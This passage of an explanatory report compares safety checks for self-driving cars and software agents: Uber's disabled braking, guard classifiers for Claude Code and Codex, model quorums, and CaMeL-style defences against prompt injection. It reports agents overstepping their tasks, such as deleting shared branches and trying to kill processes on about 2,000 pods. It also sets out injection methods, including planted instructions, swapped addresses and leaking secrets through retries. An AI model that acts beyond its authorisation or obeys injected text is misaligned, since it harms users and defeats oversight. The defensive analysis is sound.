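Uber added the pause because it feared that false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. This concern was reasonable, since needless hard braking would make rear-end crashes more likely. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not attribute those crashes to false alarms.

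Removing the pause alone would not have been enough, because Uber limited how quickly braking could increase. At that rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, and only 1.2 seconds remained. The table shows the calculated impact speed if braking had started 1.2 seconds before impact and the woman had stayed in the car's path.

| Braking | Impact speed (mph) |
|---|---|
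| As it happened | 39 |
| No pause, Uber's limits at the time | 35 |
| No pause, braking increases four times as fast | 23 |
| Full braking the road allowed, after 0.2 s for the brakes to respond | 14 |

### What faster inference would have changed

Computing delay is much shorter than Uber's pause. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes a driving model with 2 billion parameters that takes 160 to 190 ms to go from camera image to planned path on an in-car computer. At 44 mph, a car travels 3.1 to 3.7 m in that time, compared with the 19 m covered during Uber's pause.

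The car needed about 41 m to stop within its braking limits, so the system had to recognise the danger about 2.2 seconds before impact, a second earlier than it did. At 2.2 seconds, it was predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. A faster chip running the same software would have produced the same wrong prediction slightly sooner.

More frequent inference could have made the tracking worse. If each new frame has a fixed chance of changing an object's class, doubling the frame rate halves how long the system keeps the object's history, on average.

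Faster inference could have helped indirectly by shortening the pause. A model as fast as NVIDIA's could check the scene five times in a second. If five checks were enough to rule out a false alarm, a model ten times as fast could finish them in a tenth of a second, and the car would travel about 17 m less during the pause. A shorter pause works only if the sensors supply new data that quickly and the false alarm disappears within that time. If a false reading lasts half a second, the system has to wait half a second however fast it computes.

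After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version identified the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber also removed the pause, allowed braking to increase four times as fast, and let the system brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph.

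### The brake that Uber switched off

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which used a radar and a camera to detect pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the car's brake module could not choose between conflicting braking commands.

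Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency brake switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The brake activated 1.4 seconds before the time of the original impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency. Much of the Volvo system's advantage came from braking immediately, which also gave her time to move out of the way.

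Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. The brake's stated limit for pedestrians was also 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed. But the British organisation Thatcham Research reproduced the crash on a test track with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Both problems that had led Uber to switch off Volvo's automatic braking could be solved. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

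### Learned drivers with a separate checker

NVIDIA sells a driving system with two parts that run in parallel. NVIDIA says that in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a learned end-to-end model does the main driving by turning sensor data directly into a driving path, while a conventional safety system adds redundancy and limits. A newer version has an arbitration layer that compares both systems' paths and chooses one, according to *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored Nikkei Business report on an industry summit. This addresses the problem of conflicting commands that Uber and Volvo had, but it makes the arbitration layer part of the safety function.

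NVIDIA argues that regulators want proof that a system stays within its intended limits, and that rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking can provide it. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told The Verge that the problem with the learned model is that "we don't know what it can't do". Euro NCAP, the car safety rater, named the CLA its best performer of 2025. This is good evidence that the car as a whole is safe, but it does not show how much the second system contributes.

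Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, uses formal distance rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Mobileye says that these encode basic safety principles that a model doesn't need to learn. For a car following another, the minimum gap is

v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2c

Here v is the speed of the rear car, u is the speed of the front car and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rule assumes that the rear car accelerates at rate a until it responds and then brakes at rate b, while the front car brakes at rate c.

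Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a = 2, b = 4 and c = 8 m/s². The gap has to be 56 m with a response time of one second, 31 m with 0.2 seconds and 26 m with 0.02 seconds. As with the robot arm, braking accounts for most of the remaining gap.

The formula relies on correct positions and speeds. In Tempe, a distance rule that used Uber's tracking would not have triggered the brakes, because the tracking showed a bicycle moving along the next lane. Volvo's brake was useful because it had its own sensors and method of detecting people. For the same reason, Mobileye combines cameras, radar and lidar with overlapping algorithms.

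Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, replaced many specialised models with a few large ones but kept a separate check. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that a single model that turns pixels into steering is too hard to understand. A separate system checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that break a limit or risk a collision. This checker also uses AI, so part of the checking is already learned. Waymo's 200 million miles are strong evidence that the whole design works, but its cars also rely on lidar, radar and detailed maps, so the mileage does not show how much the checker contributes.

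### The case for a single model

Wayve, a British company, relies mainly on an end-to-end model. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says the company wants to supply many manufacturers and can't build a separate network for each application. One general model spreads the cost and adapts quickly. These are good reasons to share a driving model, but they don't show that it is safe without a separate brake.

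The Tempe crash supports a safety argument for end-to-end learning. Engineers had written the rules that discarded the woman's tracking history and didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A model trained to drive directly from video doesn't have to classify an object before avoiding it. But it may still fail on an unfamiliar scene, and engineers would find that fault harder to locate than Uber's.

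The Japanese company Turing also uses a single model to turn camera images into driving commands. Nikkei Business reports drives in Tokyo without human intervention and tests on snowy roads, but gives no failure rates.

End-to-end driving may not need a very fast chip. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only model with 68 million parameters, about a thirtieth as many as NVIDIA's in-car model. In simulation, KE:SAI's model scored higher than two earlier NVIDIA models. A model this small should run quickly on ordinary hardware, so the remaining obstacle is the lack of evidence that it is safe on real roads.

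### A hazard that a collision check misses

A car can also fail when it isn't about to hit anything, for example by entering a closed area, skipping a required stop or choosing a route it doesn't have enough fuel to finish. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) introduced such faults into the commands of a simulated car. Their monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if it would lead to a collision risk or make the mission impossible. A fallback controller then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

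The table shows the results of 108 runs with each method.

| Monitor | Mission success | Faults detected | Restricted-area violations | Time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Collision check with a Simplex fallback | 44% | 0% | 31% | 12.2 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 29% | 0.003 |
| Mission rules and collision check, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% | 0.08 |

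The collision check did not detect any of the mission faults, because the commands were safe by its rules. Checking only the current state detected some of them, but often too late to save the mission. Looking one step ahead gave a success rate of 52%, compared with 72% for four steps and 73% for eight. In a smaller test of a learned driver, with 36 runs per method, the driver completed 28% of its missions alone, 25% with a collision check and 75% with the new monitor.

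The monitor takes only 0.08 ms, so faster inference would add almost nothing. In all 30 runs that still failed, the fallback had taken over but could not rescue the mission, often in dense traffic. The monitor had detected the fault late or not at all in nine of them. A better fallback would probably help more than a faster check.

Looking ahead also causes false alarms. In runs without faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. It also needs the restricted areas defined in advance, and the tests used only a simple simulator.

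### When a separate brake is worth having

A separate automatic braking system can prevent crashes by detecting hazards that the learned driver misses, but it can also cause crashes by braking when there is no hazard. Suppose the learned driver misses one serious hazard every 10 million miles and the braking system catches 80% of them, preventing one crash every 12.5 million miles. If the system brakes falsely every 100,000 miles and one false stop in 1,000 causes a crash, false stops cause one crash every 100 million miles, so the system prevents eight times as many crashes as it causes.

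If false stops were ten times as common, the brake would cause more crashes than it prevented. If instead it used the same perception as the driver, and so caught only 10% of the missed hazards, it would merely break even. Severity also matters, since hitting a pedestrian at 40 mph is usually much worse than being hit from behind in traffic.

An independent rule-based brake is therefore worth keeping if it has its own sensors, rarely brakes unnecessarily, and can brake hard enough to reduce the severity of a crash it cannot prevent. It suits hazards that a rule can define by distance and speed. A closed road or an impossible route needs a different check, and a car on a railway crossing may need to keep moving instead of braking.

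Faster inference does not remove the need for such a brake, because the learned driver can still be wrong. A more reliable driver might remove that need. If the driver in the example missed only one hazard every 100 million miles, the same brake would prevent one crash every 125 million miles and still cause one every 100 million. It would need fewer false alarms to prevent more crashes than it causes.

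## A second model that checks every action of a software agent

A software agent acts through tool calls. The language model writes a request in a fixed format, for example to run a command or open a web page, and ordinary software carries it out. Nothing changes outside the model until that software acts, so a developer can insert a check just before it does. The check can miss a dangerous action or block a harmless one.

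A guard model can also check the files and web pages that the agent reads for hostile instructions, or read the agent's text as it is generated and stop it partway. Stopping partway suits a chatbot, whose text can itself do harm. For an agent, it is usually better to judge the complete request, because an unfinished command does no harm and a deletion command may not name its target until the end.

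### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, checks both inputs and actions in its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent originally asked the user to approve each command and file change. In March 2026, Anthropic added auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design and gives its error rates.

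Many actions skip the classifier. Fixed rules allow the agent to read files and search text. It may also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo those edits. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the classifier, which runs on Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range Claude model. It works in two stages:

1. A fast filter reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then outputs a single token to allow or block the action. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
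2. If the filter blocks the action, the same model reads the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.

If the reasoning stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way.

The classifier does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. It does not receive the contents of files and web pages either, so hostile instructions in them do not reach it. When Anthropic included this material, the classifier did worse on a test of real mistakes. The classifier had the fewest misses when it received only the tool calls, without the user's messages, but it then blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

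Anthropic does not publish the added delay in milliseconds. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* mentions only a possible small effect on latency, cost and token use. The reasoning stage can reuse most of the filter's work on the prompt, because their prompts differ only in the final instruction.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Filter and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
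| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but does more than the user authorised. In one case, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

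In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not authorised it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

OpenAI uses a similar check in its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. In an example from OpenAI's own use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review, and the reviewer denied seven. On synthetic tests, it missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of attacks that used hostile instructions. These rates are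 lower than Anthropic's 17%, but the tests differ, and synthetic cases may be easier to recognise than real ones.

### What faster inference would add

Suppose each check needs 500 tokens of reasoning and the model writes 100 tokens per second, so a check takes five seconds. If 8.5% of 1,000 harmless actions need reasoning, as in auto mode, the agent waits about seven minutes. If all 1,000 need it, the agent waits 83 minutes. At the HC1's 17,000 tokens per second, the wait for all 1,000 would be 29 seconds, not counting the time to read the prompts. With a model that fast, a developer could drop the filter and have the checker reason about every action.

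Sending every action to the reasoning stage would probably reduce the number of missed dangers, but not by much. Of the overeager actions in Anthropic's test, the filter let 6.6% through and the reasoning stage approved another 10.4%, about one in nine of those it received. If the reasoning stage had also received the actions the filter missed and caught them at the same rate, the total miss rate would have fallen from 17% to 11%. The actual gain could be smaller, because actions that get past a cautious filter are probably harder to recognise.

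Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Faster inference makes it practical for a classifier to read more information before each action, but the developer still has to know which information matters.

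Cost already seems to be a minor obstacle. In August 2026, Anthropic announced auto mode as the default on its individual and team plans and stopped charging those customers for the classifier's tokens.

### A quorum for infrastructure changes

Cheap inference also lets a developer use several checkers. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, June 2026) proposes this for agents that manage cloud infrastructure, such as databases, firewalls and access rights. In the paper's example, an agent has to free some disk space. It finds a backup folder named "active", takes the name to mean that the backups are still in progress, and deletes the only copies from which the company could restore its database. The agent has permission to run the command, so a fixed policy would allow it.

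In the proposed system, the agent submits a description of the change and the evidence for it. The control software gives the change a risk score between 0 and 1:

base = max(blast radius × privilege, γ × irreversibility, λ × data sensitivity)

risk = 1 − (1 − base) × (1 − η × uncertainty)

Blast radius is the share of the infrastructure the change affects, and privilege is the level of access it requires. The operator sets the constants γ, λ and η. The base score is the largest of the three terms, so a permanent deletion scores high even if the data is not sensitive. With γ = 0.8, a fully irreversible action has a base score of at least 0.8. If uncertainty and η are both 0.5, a base score of 0.8 gives a risk of 0.85.

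Two, four or seven models then vote, depending on the risk. They come from different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Riskier changes need more weighted votes, and a model in a critical role can veto a change if it is confident enough. None of the models can change the infrastructure directly, so a separate gate verifies their signed votes and then carries out the change.

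An approval also expires if the relevant part of the infrastructure has changed since the models examined it. This guards against acting on outdated information, as a robot might when it relies on old camera images. A faster vote leaves less time for the infrastructure to change.

He and Yu tested a prototype on 370 synthetic changes, 120 of them unsafe, with five runs each.

| Check | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
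|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| Proposing model checks itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The panel of copies was no better than the proposing model checking itself, which fits the earlier point that voting cannot remove shared errors. But the copies were all of a compact, fast model, so some of the difference between the two panels may come from that model being weaker. The mixed panel approved 8.4% of unsafe changes in a simulation where its errors were fully correlated, and 3.7% without vetoes.

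The 0.3% is only about two approvals in 600 runs, and it probably makes the system look better than it is. He and Yu generated the scenarios from templates and used some of them to set the weight of each model's vote. A real company's infrastructure would produce combinations that no template covers.

The median delay was 1.45 seconds with two models, at a cost of about half a cent, and 4.12 seconds with seven, at about eight cents. With seven models, checking 1,000 high-risk changes in a row would take 69 minutes and cost $80. For comparison, He and Yu assumed, but did not measure, a median of 12 minutes for human review. They consider the panel too slow for operations that happen many times a second. Hard-wired chips could shorten the delay, but the prototype used four kinds of model, and each kind would need its own chip.

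### False alarms over a long task

Even a low false-alarm rate adds up. If each checked action has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in n actions is

1 − (1 − 0.004)^n

The table applies the same calculation to the other false-alarm rates above.

| Checked actions | Auto mode (0.4%) | Mixed panel (3.1%) | Fast filter alone (8.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
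| 50 | 18% | 79% | 99% |
| 200 | 55% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In Claude Code's auto mode, a false alarm usually requires only one retry. If every false alarm ended the task, an agent could hardly ever finish 1,000 actions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user to take over, or ends the process if no user is available. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would reach the 20-block limit after about 5,000 checked actions, or 83 minutes for an agent that submitted one action per second.

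If one in 1,000 checked actions is dangerous and auto mode's error rates for overeager actions apply, the fast filter alone would block about 850 harmless actions in every 10,000 actions and miss 0.7 dangerous ones on average. Adding the reasoning stage would reduce the blocked harmless actions to 40 but raise the missed dangerous ones to 1.7. Accepting one more miss to avoid 810 interruptions makes sense if a dangerous action would typically destroy an afternoon's work, but not if the agent can delete a customer database. A developer might therefore reasonably use the filter alone for the few most destructive commands.

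### Human approval of a fast agent

Before auto mode, users checked Claude Code's requests themselves. They approved 93% of them according to Anthropic's March account, and 97% according to its August one. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic therefore tested users' attention. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89% to 89.6%. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, a point that users of a faster agent reach sooner.

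Anthropic has an interest in this result. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

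Faster agents also make it more tempting to skip approval. Suppose a person takes ten seconds to consider each of the 720 requests in OpenAI's example, or two hours in all. If the agent needs two seconds per action, its 10,000 actions take 5.6 hours, and approval is about a quarter of the total time. If the agent is ten times as fast, approval is 78% of the total. In Claude Code, 62% of users have already turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

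People may do better if they review an agent's plan before it starts acting. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but 3% of its individual requests. Some of the plan rejections surely concern taste rather than danger, but they show that users read plans. A person could approve the plan and leave the individual actions to a classifier. Anthropic still advises users to review the actions themselves when an agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

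### Stopping an agent after it has acted

Another approach is to let the agent work and stop it when something looks wrong. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails. In 35 seconds, a model that writes 100 tokens per second produces 3,500 tokens, while one that writes 17,000 per second produces 595,000. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice the problem.

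The number of actions grows less than the number of tokens because the agent also has to wait for its commands to run. The table shows how many 100-token commands an agent could complete in 35 seconds, not counting the time to read the results.

| Time to run one command | At 100 tokens per second | At 17,000 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ms | 23 | 69 |
| 20 ms | 34 | 1,350 |

Compared with the slower model, the faster one gets through three times as many slow commands, such as calls to a distant server, and about 40 times as many quick ones, such as deleting local files.

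A single command can also do all the damage. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A halt 35 seconds later would probably have been too late, however slowly the model wrote. Stopping a model's output doesn't stop a command already running on another machine.

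Halting an agent after it has acted therefore suits actions that someone can undo. Version control can restore an edited file, but nobody can recall a customer list once a stranger has copied it. Developers can make some actions reversible, for instance by moving deleted files to a holding area for a day. Actions that remain irreversible need a check beforehand. OpenAI uses both approaches, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxes and blocking safeguards alongside monitoring.

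A check that runs before each action has to keep up with the agent. At 17,000 tokens per second, an agent writes a 100-token command in about 6 ms. If each check took one second, the agent would spend most of its time waiting, giving its users a strong reason to turn the check off. Very fast agents therefore make fast guard models much more valuable, even if speed doesn't make each verdict more accurate.

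### When the checker is less capable than the agent

The fastest guard models are small and may not understand what a more capable agent is doing. OpenAI's tests support this concern. Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful models were better both at recognising risk and at working out what the user wanted. OpenAI's reviewer is GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. The HC1's Llama 3.1 8B is far weaker, so it can't be assumed to match the error rates of either company's checker.

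The checker's job is easier than the agent's in some ways. It can recognise a command that deletes a database without knowing how to repair one. Trębacz and colleagues also point out that training pushes the main agent to finish the task, so it may treat an approval step as another obstacle. A separate checker only has to decide whether the action should run.

Other parts of the job are hard. If an agent writes a script that builds and runs a command, the checker has to work out what that command will do. It also has to judge whether a vague request authorizes a drastic action, which is where Anthropic's much larger classifier made most of its mistakes. Faster inference would let a small model reason longer about such cases, but the model might still lack the knowledge to get them right.

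A tempting compromise is to let a small model examine everything and pass only suspicious actions to a large one. The large model then never receives the dangers that the small one misses. If the small model misses 20% and the large one misses 10% of what it receives, the combination misses

1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%

The large model alone would miss 10%. A developer should therefore send irreversible actions straight to the large model. A small, fast model is more useful where no model currently checks actions, such as the edits inside the project folder that auto mode lets through. It can only add protection there, though it will raise some false alarms.

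Some commands are so dangerous that a classifier should not make the final decision about them. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists actions that Claude Code never approves automatically, such as deleting certain critical folders. Users and companies can add their own prohibitions, which apply in every mode. These rules don't require judging what the user meant, and persuasive text on a web page cannot change them.

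## CaMeL and fixed permission rules for software agents

A guard model that misses 1% of dangerous actions may be good enough against an agent's own mistakes, but an attacker can keep trying until the guard misses one. In 2025, Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a design for defending software agents against prompt injection attacks. In CaMeL, the final decision on each action follows fixed rules.

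### Prompt injection

A language model receives the user's request and the documents it reads as a single stream of text, and it has no reliable way to tell instructions from data. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or file, and the agent carries it out as if the user had written it. Florian Tramèr, who helped design CaMeL, points out in an article by Schmidt Sciences that the attack takes place "in completely static data". The attacker needs access only to something the agent will read.

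Training makes models more resistant to attacks, but test results can overstate that resistance. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in a benchmark that Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. Yet OpenAI's automated attack system, GPT-Red, consistently got past the same model's defences, according to *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026).

### One model plans, another reads

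CaMeL builds on a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison to divide the agent's work between two models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the newer design works:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the user's emails or files. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
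2. An interpreter runs the program. When a step needs information from an email or file, the interpreter passes the text to a reading model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their tags.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these policies as Python functions that check the call's arguments and tags, then allow or deny it.

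As in the Simplex design for robots, a learned model proposes actions but fixed code decides whether they happen.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planning model might write this program:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
address = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes)
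name = ask_reader("the document Bob requested", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(address, document)
```

An attacker who can edit the notes might add an instruction for the agent to forward every file. The instruction has no effect because the planning model wrote the program before the interpreter opened the notes.

The attacker could instead replace Bob's address with their own. The program stays the same, but the reading model returns the attacker's address. Willison's original design had no tags and would have sent the document. In CaMeL, the tag shows that the address came from the notes, and the email policy accepts only recipients that the user already trusts. The interpreter therefore blocks the email or asks the user.

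An attacker might still succeed by changing the document's name to that of a salary list. The policy would block the email if Bob isn't allowed to read the list. If he is allowed, the email would go out even though he never asked for it.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example of how tags combine. An agent reads one email that only Alex and Priya may read, and another that only Alex and Marco may read. The people who may read a reply based on both are

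{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the agent can't send the reply to Marco without approval. The rule prevents a leak here even though nobody has attacked the agent.

### Tasks lost and tokens used

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks involving email, chat, banking and travel, plus attacks hidden in the data. CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in its original evaluation, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025). *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task. In a rerun, *SecureClaw* (2026) found that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own defence completed 59 tasks but let a few attacks through.

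*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), the largest comparison, covers 15 open models, 13 of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer. It tested each defence against 13,935 attacks.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 35.7% | 28,100 |
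| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but the agents completed less than half as many ordinary tasks and used more than three times as many tokens. Small models often write programs that don't run. One model failed to produce a working program in 68% of attempts, and CaMeL allows up to ten rounds of repairs, which use more tokens.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced success rates less for stronger models on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. The average drop was 21.6 percentage points across five models, but 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

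Switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed, according to Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) in *The LLMbda Calculus*. Their own agent, whose checks are always on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks, and a computer-checked proof covers the code that enforces its rules.

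### Permissions written by a model

Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT also enforce permissions with ordinary code, but the agent's own model writes those permissions for each task, so its mistakes can let attacks through. Progent's policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models tested. Larger models didn't write safer policies. Within the Qwen3 family, the share of successful attacks rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest.

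CapLite uses fixed code, not a model, to write the permissions. The code sorts tools into those that read and those that change something, based on verbs such as "get" and "send" in their names and documentation. The model must commit to all its changes before it reads any outside data. The code then checks that every recipient, amount, file identifier or web address in a change appears in the user's request.

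In the earlier example, Bob's address appears only in the notes, so CapLite would stop and ask the user to confirm it. The benchmark counted such questions as failures, but they caused only 8 to 12% of CapLite's failures on ordinary tasks. Poor planning by the small models was a more common cause.

Xu and colleagues also found that removing the final check raised the share of ordinary tasks completed by eight of the models from 25.6% to 31.2%, but allowed 106 of 7,432 attacks to succeed. That might be acceptable for an agent that sorts photos, but not for one that makes bank transfers.

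### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

CaMeL fits poorly when the agent has to read something before it knows what to do. If a user writes "do what the client asks in this email", the instructions are in the untrusted data. Most of the task failures Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the program had no step for something the agent discovered later.

The planner can prepare for more possibilities, but its programs become much longer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that click on a screen. The resulting programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo. Roughly half the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

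Microsoft's FIDES is more flexible because the model can choose each action after receiving the result of the last one, while fixed rules track everything it has read. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that handles bug reports. A hostile report contains instructions to read a file of passwords and post the contents publicly. The model may read the file, but the session then counts as private, so the rule for public comments blocks the post.

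This flexibility makes the rules coarser. After the agent reads one untrusted report, FIDES treats the rest of the session as untrusted unless the developer removes the report. Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, and GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI, also has an experimental version.

### What faster inference changes

Faster inference shortens the delay from CaMeL's extra model calls. Tallam and Miller estimate that a call to GPT-4 takes one to two seconds, so an agent that checks ten emails one after another could take more than ten seconds. If each answer were 100 tokens long, an HC1 would generate all ten in 59 ms, not counting the time to read the emails.

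A small, fast model suits the reading role best. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, and running the reading model on the user's own device would keep private emails from the planner's provider. Frozen weights are also less of a problem here than in a guard model. An attacker may find a phrase that makes the reading model return a false value, but the model can't take actions, and the policies still limit where that value can go.

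The planning role is harder for a small model, and low token prices don't help much if the model can't write the program. In tests by Xu and colleagues, CaMeL used 211,600 tokens per task with Llama 3.1 8B, the HC1's model. That would cost about 0.16 cents at The Kaitchup's estimated price for the HC1. But the agent completed only 11.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 20.6% without CaMeL.

A developer could use some of the extra speed to generate several plans for each task. Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL succeeded on 28% of tasks with one plan and 57% with the best of five, in a test of 109 screen-based tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without CaMeL. The models can write these plans in parallel, but the system still needs a way to choose the right one. Trying them in turn would be risky if a plan could send an email before failing.

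Cheaper inference could also make flexible planning more affordable. In the same study, CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while a version of FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it reran the planner with the full history at every step. Most of those extra tokens are probably input, so a chip for this kind of planning would need to both process long prompts and generate text quickly.

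The protection comes from the policy check, which is ordinary code and needs no inference. Attackers can also use fast chips to make more attempts. If they make ten times as many against a classifier with a fixed miss rate, about ten times as many will succeed, whereas a rule that correctly forbids an action will block every attempt at it.

However, faster inference can worsen a flaw in the surrounding software. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL retries failed programs without tracking what the failures reveal. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each retry can leak one bit of it. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so 14 well-chosen retries would be enough to identify it. Faster inference speeds this up, but a low limit on retries restricts the leak at any speed.

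### Gaps in the tracking

The tags protect a value only where the interpreter tracks it. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can miss information revealed by a step that doesn't run. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so the variable keeps its public tag. The program can then send an email that reveals that the balance is high.

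Tracking can also fail between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read job applications from a database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database. The coordinator copied the first agent's summary into its request to the third agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted. The third agent then emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

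The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and preserving the tags between agents. Averaged over five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the separate channels. On the maintenance benchmark, the fix lowered task success by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

### Harmful actions that the rules allow

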